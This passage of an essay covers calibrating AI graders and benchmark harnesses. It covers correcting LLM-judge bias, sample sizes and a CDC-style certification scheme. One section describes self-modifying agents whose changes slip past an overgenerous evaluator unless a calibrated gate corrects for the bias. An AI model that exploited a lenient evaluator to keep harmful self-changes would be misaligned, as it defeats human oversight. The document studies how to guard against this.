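A manufacturer can correct a cholesterol analyser with one number, but correcting an AI judge takes at least two. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones (its specificity). It would pass 0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60 percent of answers from a model that is right half the time, and 84 percent from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 24.

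Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true score} = \frac{\text{raw score} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the weaker model, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the right answer. Evaluators estimate the judge's two rates from a calibration set that humans have also labelled.

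Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95 percent intervals contained the human result 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Narrower intervals need many more human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases give an interval 10 points wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, an interval of 3 points would take about 2,200. They also asked whether people might as well use the same number of labels to score the model directly. On Chatbot Arena, direct scoring gave less scatter than any of the seven judges they examined, but on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini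 did better than direct scoring.

Calibrating a judge once and using it on many models could still save work if its error rates stay the same across models, as Lee and colleagues assume. If it misjudges one model's long, confident answers more often, the correction will be wrong for that model, much as direct LDL tests are wrong for some patients' blood. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes another way to calibrate judges but warns that the method may not be reliable for groups of answers missing from the calibration data. The method also inherits any faults in the human labels.

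Lonkar studied agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools, and a gate that decides whether to keep each change. The gate measures how much the everyday evaluator overrates a change compared with a fixed reference procedure, and subtracts a cautious estimate of that bias. In a simulation where the evaluator was 25 points too generous, a gate without this correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The calibrated gate accepted none. (With an evaluator only 10 points too generous, neither gate accepted any.)

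The calibrated gate needed a lot of data. With 5,000 tasks and 5,000 calibration cases for each change and measure, it missed real improvements of 25 points between a quarter and a half of the time. With 20,000 of each, it caught them all. Lonkar's planning formulas give a guarantee that holds for any pattern of results, so they require far larger samples than an ordinary calculation would. For a margin of 3 points with a 5 percent error allowance on each part, that comes to more than 100,000 evaluation tasks and 400,000 calibration cases. Lonkar calls the formulas conservative and hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

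In a much smaller test, Lavinda (2026), *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT one verified set of results from a chemistry experiment and five versions that each contained a deliberate error. ChatGPT found three of the five errors when asked to evaluate the results, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised unfounded doubts about the correct set. Finding three of five errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, and Lavinda scored the answers herself, knowing which sets contained errors. The method is more useful than the result, because planted errors show whether a grader catches mistakes that everybody agrees are mistakes.

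### Why forty tasks are too few

CDC's protocol works with 40 specimens because a single cholesterol result varies by only 2 or 3 percent. An AI task gives only a pass or a fail, and at a pass rate near 50 percent the standard deviation of one result is 50 percentage points.

The formula that gave the Virginia chemists about 21 samples for a bias of 3 percent also works here, with 50 in place of 3 for the scatter. If two evaluators use separate sets of tasks, each needs

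$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{3.24 \times 50}{3}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}800$$

tasks for a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 points.

Evaluators can do much better by sharing tasks, since neither then gets a harder set by luck. Only the tasks on which their verdicts differ provide information about bias. If they differ on 10 percent of tasks, the number is

$$n = 3.24^2 \times \frac{0.10 - 0.03^2}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}150$$

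| Tasks on which the verdicts differ | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 570 |
| 10% | 1,150 |
| 20% | 2,300 |
| 40% | 4,650 |
| 50% | 5,800 |

At 50 percent, the two verdicts agree no more often than two coin tosses, and sharing tasks no longer helps.

With 40 shared tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points. Suppose a harness passes only if its total score equals the reference's, and the two give different results on 10 percent of tasks. An unbiased harness would pass about 20 percent of the time and one with a 3-point bias about 17 percent, so the result would reveal little about bias.

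### A worked scheme

No source proposes this scheme, which is inferred from the cholesterol record and the papers above. Its limits are judgement calls. It certifies a harness and its grader together, only for software repair tasks, and aims to reject systems with a bias of 3 points or more.

For the reference, a founding organisation keeps one version of a harness and a written rubric. Three experts score each repair separately, and the majority decides. Before each round, the organisation tests 200 tasks to estimate how often verdicts differ, then uses that rate to set the number of tasks for the round. The figures below assume that verdicts differ 10 percent of the time and that a round has 1,200 tasks.

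To join the network, a candidate would run the reference evaluation with its own staff, computers and experts in four quarterly rounds, totaling 4,800 tasks. It would be admitted if its overall pass rate was within 0.9 percentage points of the founder's. This rule would admit 95 percent of unbiased candidates and reject about 90 percent of those with a bias of 1.5 points. CDC allows its network members only a third of the bias it allows test manufacturers, but a limit strict enough to catch a bias of 1 point here would take about 10,000 tasks. After joining, a member whose pass rate differed from the founder's by more than 1.8 points in one round would get a warning, and if this happened in two rounds in a row, it would have to stop certifying.

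**Blind testing.** The maker first freezes its harness and grader. A member then draws 1,200 unpublished tasks at random and runs both the maker's harness and the reference harness itself. The maker of a cholesterol analyser could not expect this, but software is easy to copy. The maker sees neither the tasks nor the scores until the end. Each task runs four times, in the order maker, reference, reference, maker, so that a change in the model's hosting partway through affects both harnesses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a similar reversal for AI judges that choose between two answers, because some judges favour whichever comes first. The first run of each harness is used to estimate the bias, and the repeats show how much the results vary by chance. The experts receive the transcripts in random order and in one format, without the harness's name or the automatic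 verdict.

Suppose the maker's grader passes 58 percent of the repairs made in the maker's own harness, while experts pass 50 percent of those repairs and 53 percent of the repairs made in the reference harness. The total bias is +5 points, made up of +8 from a lenient grader and −3 from a harness that lowers the model's performance. Each bias has to be within 1.8 points of zero, so the maker cannot meet the limit by letting one offset the other.

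| True bias | Chance of meeting one limit |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 point | 81% |
| 2 points | 41% |
| 3 points | 9% |
| 4 points | Under 1% |

**Renewal.** The certificate lasts six months, and ends sooner if the maker changes the harness, the grader's prompt or the model behind the grader. It also ends when a new generation of models behaves differently enough for verdicts to differ on many more tasks. Evaluators could detect this from the records that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping for every reviewed case: the grader version, rubric version, threshold, output and human label. Renewal takes another 1,200 tasks. If renewal were lighter, like CDC's, and used only 600 tasks, a harness with a 3-point bias would meet a limit 18 percent of the time, and an unbiased one would miss it 16 percent of the time.

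The cost would be far above CDC's $5,000. If three experts spend 20 minutes each on a repair, scoring one maker's 1,200 repairs takes 1,200 hours, and scoring the reference harness's repairs takes another 1,200. At $100 an hour, that is $240,000 for the first maker. Other makers tested on the same tasks and model could share the reference half of that cost. Experts could also score fewer repairs, as in *SWE-Cycle*, where annotators checked every case in which an AI judge and a scripted test disagreed but only a tenth of the cases in which they agreed.

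The supply of tasks is the tighter constraint. Members would need 4,800 new tasks a year, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 in total. The scheme could work for short tasks that people produce in large numbers, such as newly reported software faults. For tasks that take days, evaluators might manage 100, which would be enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

### Objections

AI capability, unlike cholesterol, is not a molecule. If there is no definitive method for measuring it, an AI reference might be just one group's opinion. Zhu and Chang warn that an evaluation can be perfectly reproducible and still support the wrong claim. Lonkar accepts that if the reference is systematically wrong, the calibration is only relative to it.

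LDL cholesterol is defined by the procedure used to measure it, and doctors can still use the results. Evaluators could likewise make their scores comparable without knowing a model's "true" capability. But decades of studies also connected CDC's scale to heart attacks. An AI reference would need a similar connection to results outside the test, such as whether software maintainers accept a model's code. Until it has one, it can show that two evaluators agree but not what their scores mean in practice.

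**Models change within months.** Lonkar takes a strict view and demands new calibration for every changed version, but a model may be out of date by the time 1,200 tasks are scored. The certificate is for the harness and grader, though, so it could cover new models much as a cholesterol laboratory's certificate covers new patients. This requires the harness and grader to treat new models the same way as earlier ones, which is plausible after a small update but doubtful for a model that works in a new way. Scores would therefore be least reliable in the first few months after such a release.

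**Developers can train on a public reference.** NAAIMES describes this contamination risk, and UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about methods while withholding sensitive datasets. But outsiders can't find faults in tasks they can't see. OpenAI could diagnose ARC Prize's harness partly because some of the games were public. A reference group could publish each set of tasks after its last use. It would also need developers to promise not to keep the tasks that evaluators send to their models.

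**Agreement can entrench a shared error.** OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes benchmark tests that reject valid repairs because the tests check for one specific change. Every evaluator who runs those tests will reach the same wrong verdict. The cholesterol system had this weakness too, and NIST protected against it by using a method based on different chemistry. The nearest equivalents for AI are planted errors and a second panel that judges the work in a different way, such as using the repaired software for a month. Both can catch particular mistakes, but neither would catch an error that all the experts share.

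**Whoever owns the reference gains power.** Adan and colleagues come closest to making this objection, though they write about evaluation infrastructure in general. They distinguish the authority to set a framework, including what counts as harm and which automatic scorers to use, from the authority to contribute tasks within it. They conclude that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. By that standard, an institute that only ran somebody else's reference would gain a certificate but little control. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, also notes that evaluators differ in their positions and interests.

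Members could share the power by taking turns writing the tasks, as CDC's laboratories once took turns preparing fresh serum. They could also use their own computers, publish every failed round, and change the rubric only by a vote. This would help, but some organisation would still have to pay for the reference and settle disputes about it. CDC did this for cholesterol, and it sold no analysers. A government institute may want its own country's AI companies to do well, and a private evaluator may depend on developers for access to their models, so it is hard to name a body everyone would trust as much.
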